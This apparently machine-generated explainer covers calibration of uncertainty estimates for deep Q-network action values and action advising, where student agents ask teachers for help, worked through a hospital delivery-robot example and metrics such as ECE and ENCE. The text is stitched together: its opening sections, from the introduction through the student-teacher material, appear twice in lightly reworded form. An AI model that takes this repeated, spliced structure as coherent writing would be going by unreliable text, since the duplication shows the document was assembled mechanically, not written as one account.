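# Calibration of uncertainty estimates for neural action values, and how overconfidence leads agents to skip requests for help

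## Action values, uncertainty and asking for advice

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns a task by trial and error from numerical rewards. Many agents estimate how good each available action is and take the one with the highest estimate. In large tasks, a neural network makes these estimates. Several techniques also measure how uncertain each estimate is, so that the agent can ask a person or a better program for help when the uncertainty is high. This works only if the uncertainty is calibrated, meaning that it roughly matches the actual error. An agent that underestimates its uncertainty will act alone when it should have asked for help.

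### States, rewards and action values

For example, a delivery robot might be at a junction in a hospital basement, on its way to a loading bay. It can reach the bay in two moves by going left through a narrow passage and up a ramp, or in four by going right along a level corridor. The ramp is often damp, and on one climb in five the robot gets stuck and someone has to pull it out. The robot can also call an operator who knows the building.

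The *state* is the agent's current situation, here the robot's position. An *action* is what the agent does in that state. After each action, the environment produces a new state and a *reward*, a number such as −1 for an ordinary move, +10 for the move that reaches the bay, or −20 for getting stuck, which ends the trip. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every state. The states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities make up a Markov decision process, in which the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action.

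The last ingredient is the *discount rate* $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The *return* is the discounted sum of the rewards that one run actually yields:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, the right-hand corridor always gives $-1 - 0.9 - 0.81 + 0.729 \times 10 = 4.58$. A successful trip up the ramp gives $-1 + 0.9 \times 10 = 8$, and a trip that ends with the robot stuck gives $-1 + 0.9 \times (-20) = -19$.

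The *action value*, or Q-value, is the expected return of taking an action in a state and then following a stated policy. In the notation of Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, it is

$$q_\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1} \,\Big|\, S_t = s, A_t = a\right].$$

For the ramp this comes to $0.8 \times 8 + 0.2 \times (-19) = 2.6$. So the long corridor is the better choice, even though the ramp beats it on four trips out of five. (No single trip up the ramp ever returns 2.6. An action value is an average, and a run can land a long way from it.)

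There is a second way to get the same number, and it's the one that learning algorithms use. The value of an action equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of whatever comes next. For the best possible policy this is the Bellman optimality equation:

$$q_*(s,a) = \sum_{s',r} p(s',r \mid s,a)\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} q_*(s',a')\right]$$

Here $p(s',r \mid s,a)$ is the probability of landing in state $s'$ with reward $r$. Suppose the passage is too narrow for the robot to turn round, so at the foot of the ramp it can only climb. Climbing is worth $0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times (-20) = 4$, so turning left at the junction is worth $-1 + 0.9 \times 4 = 2.6$, as before.

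### How a deep Q-network learns

The robot doesn't start out with these probabilities. It has to learn action values from trips. The classic method, Q-learning, keeps a table with one estimate $Q(s,a)$ for each state and action, and after every move shifts the relevant entry a little towards the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action:

$$Q(S_t,A_t) \leftarrow Q(S_t,A_t) + \alpha\left[R_{t+1} + \gamma \max_a Q(S_{t+1},a) - Q(S_t,A_t)\right]$$

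If the table gives 5 for turning left and 10 for the foot of the ramp, and the step size $\alpha$ is 0.1, turning left once produces a target of $-1 + 0.9 \times 10 = 8$ and raises the entry from 5 to 5.3. With a table, the estimates converge to the true optimal values as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state.

A table of action values is impractical when the states are camera images, because hardly any image occurs twice. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) replaced the table with a neural network, now called a deep Q-network (DQN), that takes in the raw pixels of Atari 2600 games and outputs one estimated value for each action.

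The first is the replay buffer, a store of past transitions, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. The agent trains on random batches from this store instead of only on its latest experience. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015) traces the idea to work by Lin in 1992 and says that it helps because mixing old and new transitions breaks up the correlation between consecutive moves, and because the agent can use a rare experience for more than one update.

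Then comes the bootstrapped target. For each transition in the batch, training pushes the network's output towards the reward plus the discounted value estimate for the next state, by minimising the squared difference:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,r,s') \sim D}\left[\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta^-) - Q(s,a;\theta)\right)^2\right]$$

$D$ is the replay buffer, and $\theta$ are the network's adjustable weights. The weights $\theta^-$ belong to the target network, a copy of the main network that takes on the new weights only at intervals, so that the target does not shift with every update. *Uncertainty Methods in Active Reinforcement Learning* (Nuttall, 2022), a master's thesis, compares uncertainty estimates for this kind of agent. Nuttall used a buffer of 10,000 transitions, trained on a batch of 64 after every move, and refreshed the target network every five episodes (an episode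 is one complete run of the task).

This procedure never supplies the true action value. Suppose the robot has climbed the ramp three times and reached the bay each time, which happens with probability $0.8^3$, or about one half. Its estimate for the foot of the ramp may then be near 10 instead of 4. This error carries back one state, to the target for turning left at the junction, which comes out near 8 instead of 2.6. The network is trained on that target as if it were data, and can fit it perfectly.

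A standard DQN also gives no sign of this. It outputs only two numbers, 8 for left and 4.58 for right. Da Silva, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues (2020) point out in *Uncertainty-Aware Action Advising for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* that such an algorithm lets one compare the expected values of actions but offers no direct way to tell how uncertain those predictions are.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

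The robot is uncertain at the junction for two reasons, and more trips would remove only one of them. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. After three climbs, the robot cannot yet tell how often climbing the ramp fails. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from randomness in the environment. Even after ten thousand climbs, the robot cannot tell from its position whether the next one will succeed.

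The arithmetic shows how differently the two behave. Returns from the left-hand route have a standard deviation of 10.8, and that figure stays put for as long as the ramp stays damp. The error in the robot's *average* shrinks with the square root of the number of trips. It is typically about 5.4 after four trips, about 1.1 after a hundred and about 0.1 after ten thousand. (This assumes that the robot simply averages whole returns. A network training on bootstrapped targets behaves less tidily.)

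*Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) traces the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" back to two notions of probability, the stable frequency of an event and the degree of a belief, and follows them through risk modelling into machine learning in the 2010s. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) has become a standard introduction. *A Review of Uncertainty for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lockwood and Si, 2022) contrasts chess, which has no aleatoric uncertainty, with poker, which has a great deal.

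The boundary between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty is less firm than the definitions suggest. Lockwood and Si call the division a context-dependent heuristic and note that adding a feature to the data can make apparent randomness disappear. If the robot had a moisture sensor, for example, it could read part of the ramp's apparent randomness off the state, but this would change the problem because the robot would have a different set of states. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* similarly says that the usual slogan, that epistemic uncertainty is reducible and aleatoric uncertainty isn't, depends heavily on what one counts as knowledge. *Machine Learning* (2025), a review that compares machine-learning researchers' usage with that of physicists, observes that in practice the former mostly use "epistemic" in a fairly narrow sense, for uncertainty about a model's parameters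 after training.

Even when uncertainty is reducible, training for longer does not guarantee that the agent will be better informed about any particular state. Lockwood and Si warn that a DQN can get worse over a long training run because it forgets how to handle the early parts of a task while it trains mostly on the later ones.

The distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty matters when an agent decides whether to ask for advice. One call to the operator can settle which corridor is better on average. A second call at the same junction would give the same answer, even if returns from the ramp still vary widely. Most advice-seeking agents therefore use epistemic uncertainty to decide when to ask. Nuttall argues that aleatoric estimates are also worth testing, because agents in real use will meet random environments. The variance networks in the thesis, which output a variance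 along with each value, measure aleatoric uncertainty.

### What it means for a stated uncertainty to be right

A weather forecaster's 70 per cent predictions of rain are calibrated if it rains on about 70 per cent of the days they cover. If the forecaster says 95 per cent and it rains only 70 per cent of the time, the forecasts are overconfident. Calibration can be judged only over many forecasts, so a single dry day does not show whether a forecaster is calibrated or overconfident.

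An agent that can ask for help only a limited number of times needs calibration and also discrimination, the ability to rank riskier cases above safer ones. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who announces a 30 per cent chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecast can't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella because it is the same every day.

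For numerical predictions, the same idea means that a 90 per cent interval should contain the true outcome 90 per cent of the time. With action values, one must also specify whether the interval is for a single return or for the action value itself, which is the expected return. An interval for the return of the next trip up the ramp has to stretch from −19 to 8, while an interval for the action value can narrow around 2.6 as trips accumulate. An interval that is good for one purpose can therefore be terrible for the other.

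### Students, teachers and a budget of advice

Agents use these estimates to decide whether to ask for help in a research setting called *action advising*. A student agent learns a task with a teacher, which may be a person or a program that already performs well. The teacher can tell the student which action it would take in the current state. The student takes that action and learns from the result as it would from any other action. The student and teacher need a common set of actions and little else, so they may use different learning methods and even different descriptions of the state. Because the student keeps exploring when it gets no advice, it can end up better than its teacher.

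Clouse (1996), in *On integrating apprentice learning and reinforcement learning*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, introduced the version in which the student asks for advice. In *Teaching on a Budget*, Torrey and Taylor (2013) instead had the teacher watch the student and choose when to give advice, up to a fixed number of times. They were thinking of human students, who have limited patience, and added that communication can be limited and that too much advice from a very different teacher may hold a student back. In their experiments on Pac-Man and Mountain Car, a task in which an underpowered car must rock its way out of a valley, the same amount of advice had different effects depending on when the student received it.

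The budget has been part of the problem ever since. *Methodical Advice Collection and Reuse in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines the task as learning the best policy $\pi_S$ for a student that can make at most $b$ queries to a skilled teacher with policy $\pi_T$. Early work used tables and other simple value functions, and *Learning on a Budget via Teacher Imitation* (2021) still described deep reinforcement learning as a considerably new domain for action advising.

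Either the teacher or the student can decide when advice is given. A teacher who decides has to watch all the time, which is tiring for a person and undermines the purpose of automation. Letting the student decide avoids this, but the student then has to judge its own ignorance. *Interactive Teaching Strategies for Agent Training* (Amir, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) compared the two arrangements on Pac-Man. The best strategy was a teacher that stepped in when the state was important and the student was about to make a mistake. After 200 training episodes, its students averaged about 3,056 points, against 2,688 for the next best strategy. No other pair of strategies differed significantly, and every strategy beat having no advice, so I would not conclude that letting students ask is worse in general.

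## Action values, uncertainty and asking for advice

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns a task by trial and error from numerical rewards. Many agents estimate how good each available action is and take the one with the highest estimate. In large tasks, a neural network makes these estimates. Several techniques also measure how uncertain each estimate is, so that the agent can ask a person or a better program for help when the uncertainty is high. This works only if the uncertainty is calibrated, meaning that it roughly matches the actual error. An agent that underestimates its uncertainty will act alone when it should have asked for help.

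### States, rewards and action values

A delivery robot on its way to a loading bay might reach a junction in a hospital basement. It can go left through a narrow passage and up a ramp to the bay, which takes two moves, or right along a level corridor, which takes four. The ramp is often damp, and on one climb in five the robot gets stuck and somebody has to pull it out. The robot can also call an operator who knows the building.

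The *state* is the agent's situation at a given moment, here the robot's position. An *action* is what the agent does in that state. After each action, the environment produces a new state and a numerical *reward*. The reward might be −1 for an ordinary move, +10 for the move that reaches the bay, and −20 for getting stuck, which ends the trip. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every state. This kind of problem is a Markov decision process, which means the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action.

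The last ingredient is the *discount rate* $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The *return* is the discounted sum of the rewards that one run actually yields:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, the right-hand corridor always gives $-1 - 0.9 - 0.81 + 0.729 \times 10 = 4.58$. The ramp gives $-1 + 0.9 \times 10 = 8$ if the robot makes it up and $-1 + 0.9 \times (-20) = -19$ if it gets stuck.

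The *action value*, or Q-value, is the expected return of taking an action in a state and then following a stated policy. In the notation of Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, it is

$$q_\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1} \,\Big|\, S_t = s, A_t = a\right].$$

For the ramp this comes to $0.8 \times 8 + 0.2 \times (-19) = 2.6$. So the long corridor is the better choice, even though the ramp beats it on four trips out of five. (No single trip up the ramp ever returns 2.6. An action value is an average, and a run can land a long way from it.)

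There is a second way to get the same number, and it's the one that learning algorithms use. The value of an action equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of whatever comes next. For the best possible policy this is the Bellman optimality equation:

$$q_*(s,a) = \sum_{s',r} p(s',r \mid s,a)\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} q_*(s',a')\right]$$

Here $p(s',r \mid s,a)$ is the probability of reaching state $s'$ with reward $r$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Suppose the passage is too narrow for the robot to turn around, so it can only climb when it is at the foot of the ramp. Climbing is worth $0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times (-20) = 4$, so turning left at the junction is worth $-1 + 0.9 \times 4 = 2.6$, as before.

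### How a deep Q-network learns

The robot doesn't start out with these probabilities. It has to learn action values from trips. The classic method, Q-learning, keeps a table with one estimate $Q(s,a)$ for each state and action, and after every move shifts the relevant entry a little towards the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action:

$$Q(S_t,A_t) \leftarrow Q(S_t,A_t) + \alpha\left[R_{t+1} + \gamma \max_a Q(S_{t+1},a) - Q(S_t,A_t)\right]$$

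Suppose the table gives 5 for turning left and 10 for the foot of the ramp, and the step size $\alpha$ is 0.1. Turning left once produces a target of $-1 + 0.9 \times 10 = 8$ and moves the entry from 5 to 5.3. With a table, the estimates converge to the true optimal values as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state.

A table doesn't work when the state is a camera image, because hardly any image occurs twice. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) introduced what researchers now call the deep Q-network (DQN), which replaced the table with a neural network that took in the raw pixels of Atari 2600 games. The network takes in a state and outputs one estimated value per action.

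The agent trains on random batches from a replay buffer, a store of past transitions, instead of only on its latest experience. Each transition consists of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015) traces the idea to work by Lin in 1992 and gives two reasons for it. Mixing old and new transitions breaks up the correlation between consecutive moves, and a rare experience can be used for more than one update.

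For each transition in the batch, training pushes the network's output towards a bootstrapped target, which is the reward plus the network's own discounted value estimate for the next state. It does so by minimising the squared difference:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,r,s') \sim D}\left[\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta^-) - Q(s,a;\theta)\right)^2\right]$$

$D$ is the replay buffer and $\theta$ are the network's adjustable weights. The weights $\theta^-$ belong to the target network, a copy of the main network that receives the new weights only at intervals, so that the target does not shift with every update. Nuttall's master's thesis, *Uncertainty Methods in Active Reinforcement Learning* (2022), compares uncertainty estimates for this kind of agent. For example, Nuttall used a buffer of 10,000 transitions, trained on a batch of 64 after every move, and refreshed the target network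 every five episodes (an episode is one complete run of the task).

This procedure never gives the network the true action value. Suppose the robot has climbed the ramp three times and reached the bay each time, which happens with probability $0.8^3$, or about one half. Its estimate for the foot of the ramp may then be near 10 instead of 4. This error carries back to the junction, where the target for turning left is near 8 instead of 2.6. The network is trained on that target as if it were data, and can fit it perfectly.

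A standard DQN gives no warning of this. It outputs only two numbers, 8 for left and 4.58 for right. Da Silva, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues (2020) point out in *Uncertainty-Aware Action Advising for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* that such an algorithm lets one compare the expected values of the actions but offers no direct way to tell how uncertain those predictions are.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

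The robot at the junction is uncertain for two reasons, and more trips would remove only one of them. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. After three climbs, the robot has too little experience to tell how often climbing the ramp fails. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from randomness in the environment. Even after ten thousand climbs, the robot could not tell from its position whether the next one would succeed.

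The arithmetic shows how differently the two behave. Returns from the left-hand route have a standard deviation of 10.8, and that figure stays put for as long as the ramp stays damp. The error in the robot's *average* shrinks with the square root of the number of trips. It is typically about 5.4 after four trips, about 1.1 after a hundred and about 0.1 after ten thousand. (This assumes that the robot simply averages whole returns. A network training on bootstrapped targets behaves less tidily.)

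*Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) traces the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" to two notions of probability, the stable frequency of an event and the degree of a belief, and follows them through risk modelling into machine learning in the 2010s. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) has become a standard introduction. *A Review of Uncertainty for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lockwood and Si, 2022) contrasts chess, which has no aleatoric uncertainty, with poker, where it matters a good deal.

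The boundary between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty is less firm than the definitions suggest. Lockwood and Si call the division a context-dependent heuristic and note that adding a feature to the data can make apparent randomness disappear. If the robot had a moisture sensor, it could predict part of the ramp's apparent randomness from the state, but the problem would also change because the robot would have a different set of states. The usual claim that epistemic uncertainty is reducible and aleatoric uncertainty isn't also depends heavily on what one counts as knowledge, according to *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*. *Machine Learning* (2025), a review that compares how machine-learning researchers and physicists use the terms, observes that machine-learning researchers mostly use "epistemic" fairly narrowly, to mean uncertainty about a model's parameters after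 training.

Even when uncertainty is called "reducible", training for longer doesn't guarantee better estimates for any particular state. Lockwood and Si warn that a DQN can get worse over a long training run because it loses what it learned about the early parts of a task while it trains mostly on the later ones.

The distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty matters when an agent decides whether to ask for help. One call to the operator can settle which corridor is better on average. A second call at the same junction would only repeat that answer, even if the returns from the ramp still vary widely. Most advice-seeking agents therefore target epistemic uncertainty. Nuttall argues that aleatoric estimates should be tried too, because agents in real use will encounter random environments.

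### What it means for a stated uncertainty to be right

Weather forecasting is a simple example of calibration. A forecaster is calibrated at the 70 per cent level if it rains on about 70 per cent of the days given a 70 per cent chance of rain. If it rains on only 70 per cent of the days given a 95 per cent chance, the forecasts are overconfident. Calibration is a property of many forecasts taken together, so a single dry day doesn't show whether a forecaster is calibrated.

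Calibrated estimates can still lack discrimination, the ability to rank riskier cases above safer ones. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who announces a 30 per cent chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. An agent that can ask for help only a limited number of times needs good discrimination as well as calibration.

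For numerical predictions, the same idea means that a 90 per cent interval should contain the true outcome 90 per cent of the time. With action values, one has to specify whether the interval is for a single return or for the action value itself, which is the average return, because an interval that is good for one could be terrible for the other. A 90 per cent interval for the return of the next trip up the ramp has to stretch from −19 to 8, while an interval for the action value can narrow around 2.6 as the agent makes more trips.

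### Students, teachers and a budget of advice

*Action advising* is the research setting in which an agent uses these estimates to decide whether to ask for help. A student agent learns a task with a teacher, which may be a person or a program that already performs well. The teacher can tell the student which action it would take in the current state. The student takes that action and learns from the result as it would from any other action. The two need to share little more than a set of actions, so they may use different learning methods and different descriptions of the state. The student can end up better than its teacher because it keeps exploring when it gets no advice.

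Clouse (1996), in *On integrating apprentice learning and reinforcement learning*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, studied students that ask a teacher for advice. In *Teaching on a Budget*, Torrey and Taylor (2013) instead had the teacher watch the student and choose when to give advice, up to a fixed number of times. They limited the advice because human students have limited patience, some settings limit communication, and too much advice from a very different teacher may even hold a student back. In their experiments on Pac-Man and on Mountain Car, a task in which an underpowered car must rock its way out of a valley, the same amount of advice had different effects depending on when the student received it.

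Later work has kept the budget. *Methodical Advice Collection and Reuse in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines the problem as learning the best student policy $\pi_S$ with at most $b$ queries to a skilled teacher with policy $\pi_T$. The early work used tables and other simple value functions, and *Learning on a Budget via Teacher Imitation* (2021) still described deep reinforcement learning as a fairly new domain for action advising.

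A student agent can decide for itself when to ask for advice, but it then has to judge its own ignorance. The alternative is a teacher who watches all the time, which is tiring for a person and undermines the purpose of automation. *Interactive Teaching Strategies for Agent Training* (Amir, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) compared the two arrangements on Pac-Man. The best strategy was a teacher that stepped in when the state was important and the student was about to make a mistake. After 200 training episodes, its students averaged about 3,056 points, against 2,688 for the next best strategy. No other pair of strategies differed significantly, and every strategy beat having no advice, so the result does not show that leaving the decision to the student is generally worse.

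Still, Amir and colleagues had reason to expect weak decisions from students, who work from noisy value estimates. As they describe Clouse's rule, the student asks for advice when the gap between its highest and lowest action values is small. After three lucky climbs, the robot's gap is $8 - 4.58 = 3.42$, which looks decisive but favours the wrong corridor. The gap measures how much the choice seems to matter, not how well the agent has learned the values.

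Da Silva and colleagues therefore gave the student a separate estimate of its epistemic uncertainty, based on the disagreement among several value predictions for the same state. At every step, the student asks for advice and takes the advised action if this estimate exceeds a preset threshold (0.11 in a small grid world, 0.1 in the Atari game Pong) and some of its advice budget remains. Otherwise it explores as usual. Da Silva and colleagues interpret low uncertainty as a sign that the value estimate is close to convergence and that the student should save its advice for later, "assuming that the uncertainty estimation is accurate".

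Back at the junction, the robot has three returns of 8 for the ramp and no others. An uncertainty measure based only on the scatter in those returns would be zero. With a request threshold of 1, say, the robot makes no call, turns left, and gets stuck on one trip in five. The operator would have told it to turn right, which would have earned about 2 more points per trip on average, so this is a missed request unless the penalty for a call is larger than that. Overestimated uncertainty is easier to notice than underestimated uncertainty, because the operator gets pointless calls and the budget runs out early, while an underestimate goes unnoticed until something goes wrong. Nuttall argues for avoiding overconfident estimates on these grounds, since an agent that understates its uncertainty doesn't ask for advice in states where it needs it.

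## What a calibrated action-value estimate is

The usual test of an uncertain numerical prediction is to count how often its intervals contain the outcome. Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018), in *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression*, apply this test at every level at once. The outcome should fall below the predicted 5 per cent mark 5 per cent of the time, below the predicted median half the time, and so on:

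$$P\left(Y \le F_X^{-1}(p)\right) = p \quad \text{for all } p \in [0,1]$$

Here $X$ is the input, $Y$ is the outcome, and $F_X^{-1}(p)$ is the $p$-quantile of the predicted distribution, the number with a share $p$ of the predicted probability below it. This property is called *quantile calibration*. It implies that the interval from the 5 per cent quantile to the 95 per cent quantile contains the outcome 90 per cent of the time. To measure the error, Kuleshov and colleagues pick levels $p_1, \dots, p_m$, find the share $\hat p_j$ of test outcomes that fall below each predicted quantile, and add up the squared differences $(p_j - \hat p_j)^2$.

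This test pools all inputs, so it can miss overconfidence in particular states. Suppose an agent's 90 per cent intervals contain the outcome every time in half of its states and 80 per cent of the time in the other half. The overall rate is 90 per cent, so the agent passes, although it is overconfident in the second half (quite possibly the states where it needs advice). *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks* (Levi, Gispan and colleagues, 2019) gives an extreme example. The outcome is drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the forecaster picks the width of each prediction at random, independently of both the input and the outcome. If each prediction is a Cauchy distribution whose scale is the absolute value of another normal draw, the predictions satisfy the formula exactly, even though their widths carry no information.

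For action values there is an even earlier problem. The formula doesn't settle what $Y$ is.

### Returns, averages and events

Suppose an action returns 0 or 10 with equal chance, and an agent has tried it 10,000 times. A single return has a standard deviation of 5, so the average of 10,000 returns has a standard error of $5/\sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.05$. The agent's belief about the action value is then centred near 5 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and its 90 per cent interval runs from about 4.92 to 5.08. This is a good interval for the action value, but it never contains the next return, which is either 0 or 10.

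Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, show the same contrast with a coin. As flips accumulate, a belief about the chance of heads narrows around one half, while a learned distribution of outcomes settles into two spikes at 0 and 1. Agents in *distributional reinforcement learning* learn the second kind of distribution. Osband and colleagues warn that mistaking one kind for the other can lead to arbitrarily poor decisions. The terminology hasn't helped, because the distribution of returns was originally called the "value distribution", as *Exploration via Epistemic Value Estimation* (2023) points out.

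A belief about an action value has a spread because the agent doesn't know which environment it is in. *Value-Distributional Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) samples from such a belief by drawing a possible version of the environment and averaging the return over the random outcomes within it. For the delivery robot, the ramp might fail on 5 per cent of climbs or on 30 per cent. Turning left is worth 6.65 on average in the first case and −0.1 in the second. The difference between those two averages is epistemic uncertainty.

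An average return also depends on what the agent does next. Suppose the robot is one move short of the junction. Moving up to the junction is worth $-1 + 0.9 \times 2.6 = 1.34$ if the robot then turns left, as it does after its three lucky climbs, and $-1 + 0.9 \times 4.58 = 3.12$ if it turns right. An interval from 1.2 to 1.5 therefore contains the value of the current policy but not the optimal value. Both targets are inconvenient, because the value of the current policy changes whenever training changes the policy, and a tester can compute the optimal value only in tasks small enough to solve. The choice of target also affects how fast uncertainty should shrink. *Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* (2017) observes that repeating an action many times should not make an agent certain of its value while the agent is still unsure what to do afterwards.

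The target can also be an event, such as "the chosen action is the best one" or "the task succeeds". The probabilities of these two events can easily differ. For example, a robot that takes the ramp reaches the bay with probability 0.8, but anyone who knows the building gives the ramp no chance of being the better route.

If an agent receives a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise, with no discounting, the value of an action equals the agent's probability of success after taking it. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (Francis-Meretzki, Mutti et al., 2026) uses this link to evaluate robots that follow written instructions. At each step $t$, it compares a predicted success probability $f(h_t)$, based on the history so far, with the final result $Y$ (1 or 0), and averages the squared error $(f(h_t) - Y)^2$. The prediction that minimises this error is the value function.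 The paper also shows why a robot's uncertainty about its next action is a poor substitute for this prediction. If the people who demonstrated the task opened and closed an empty gripper at random, the robot will be very unsure what to do with the gripper, even though the gripper doesn't affect the result at that point.

### Calibrated probabilities

For a classifier, the target is the event that its answer is right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

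$$P\left(\hat Y = Y \mid \hat P = p\right) = p \quad \text{for all } p \in [0,1],$$

where $\hat Y$ is the predicted class and $\hat P$ is the network's confidence in it. Of a hundred answers with confidence 0.8, eighty should be right. Since hardly any two answers have exactly the same confidence, testers sort $n$ answers into bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ by confidence and compute the *expected calibration error*:

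$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \left|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\right|$$

Here $\text{acc}(B_m)$ is the share of answers in bin $B_m$ that are right, and $\text{conf}(B_m)$ is their average confidence. Suppose 60 answers have a confidence of 0.95 and 48 of them are right, while 40 have a confidence of 0.65 and 26 are right. The ECE is $0.6 \times 0.15 + 0.4 \times 0 = 0.09$. An underconfident network could have the same ECE, because the absolute value hides the direction of the error. Comparing accuracy with confidence in each bin shows the direction.

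The same measure applies to an agent that turns its beliefs about action values into a probability that its preferred action is best. The tester must then know the best action in each test state, which again requires a small task or a very good reference policy.

### Calibrated variances

Many uncertainty methods report a variance instead of a probability. Levi and colleagues define calibration for this case by grouping predictions with the same stated variance. Within each group, the average squared error should equal that variance:

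$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\mu(X) - Y)^2 \mid \sigma(X)^2 = \sigma^2\right] = \sigma^2 \quad \text{for all } \sigma$$

In practice, they sort the predictions by stated standard deviation, divide them into $N$ bins, and compare the root of the mean stated variance (RMV) in each bin with the root mean squared error (RMSE):

$$\text{ENCE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \frac{\left|\text{RMV}(j) - \text{RMSE}(j)\right|}{\text{RMV}(j)}$$

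This *expected normalized calibration error* detects random widths that pass the quantile test, because it bins wide and narrow predictions separately.

The choice of $Y$ matters a great deal here. If $q$ is the true action value, $\mu$ is the estimate and $G$ is a fresh return, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\mu - G)^2\right] = (\mu - q)^2 + \text{Var}(G).$$

In the example with returns of 0 and 10, the agent's stated standard deviation is 0.05 and its typical error against single returns is 5. A tester who compared the two would conclude that the agent is overconfident by a factor of 100, even though its belief about the action value is fine. Raising the stated standard deviation to 5 would be worse than leaving it alone, because the agent would keep asking for advice however much it had learned.

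A belief about an action value has to be tested against the action value itself, which nobody observes directly. Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, explain the difficulty with X-rays. Suppose a model gives each scan in a large group a 50 per cent chance of needing a cast. Every scan may be ambiguous, or half may clearly need a cast and half clearly not, with the model unable to tell which is which. If one doctor judges each scan, the verdicts split evenly in both cases. A second independent verdict per scan distinguishes the cases, because the two doctors disagree half the time if the scans are ambiguous and never if they are clear.

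*The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* (2026) gives a matching condition for yes-or-no outcomes. A model states a probability $m$ and a variance $\sigma^2$, and $f^*(X)$ is the true probability for input $X$. Among inputs with the same stated pair, the average of $f^*(X)$ should be $m$, and

$$\text{Var}\left(f^*(X) \mid m, \sigma^2\right) = \sigma^2.$$

When both conditions hold, one can read $\sigma^2$ as epistemic uncertainty.

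The same trick works for returns. Take two independent returns $G$ and $G'$ from the same state and action, under the same policy. Their random parts cancel on average, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(G - \mu)(G' - \mu)\right] = (q - \mu)^2.$$

A tester can therefore estimate the squared error of an action value without knowing the true value, and check whether it matches the stated variance across many states. This check can take a lot of data. With returns of 0 and 10, each product is about 25 or −25, while the stated variance is 0.0025, so a tester who took one pair per state would need hundreds of millions of pairs. Taking 10,000 returns from each of a few dozen states would be enough, and would require far less data.

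A simulator makes it easy to collect repeated returns. In *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?*, Prasad (2026) saved copies of a game in mid-play and restarted from them 2,000 times per action, each time forcing the chosen action and then letting the agent play on. In Prasad's first attempt, copying the game also copied its random-number generator, so every run replayed the same future. The supposedly true distribution of returns shrank to a single point, and every risk the agent had predicted appeared not to exist. Prasad noticed the error only because a game with random events had started to behave deterministically. Outside a simulator, it may be impossible to repeat an action from the same starting point. For example, Ahdritz and colleagues note that a health outcome occurs only once per patient.

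### Decision calibration

An agent deciding whether to ask for advice doesn't need its uncertainty to be right in every respect. It needs to predict the consequences of acting and of asking. Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, turn this into a definition. Let $\hat p(X)$ be the predicted distribution over outcomes, $p^*(X)$ the true one, $\delta$ a rule that turns a prediction into a decision, and $\ell$ the loss that results. A predictor is *decision calibrated* for a class of losses and rules if, for every loss and rule in the class with the same set of possible decisions,

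$$\mathbb{E}_X\, \mathbb{E}_{\hat Y \sim \hat p(X)}\left[\ell(\hat Y, \delta(\hat p(X)))\right] = \mathbb{E}_X\, \mathbb{E}_{Y \sim p^*(X)}\left[\ell(Y, \delta(\hat p(X)))\right].$$

The left side is the average loss the decision maker expects from the predictions alone, and the right side is its actual average loss. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) treats calibration in general this way, as a limit on how well a given set of tests can distinguish the predicted world from the real one.

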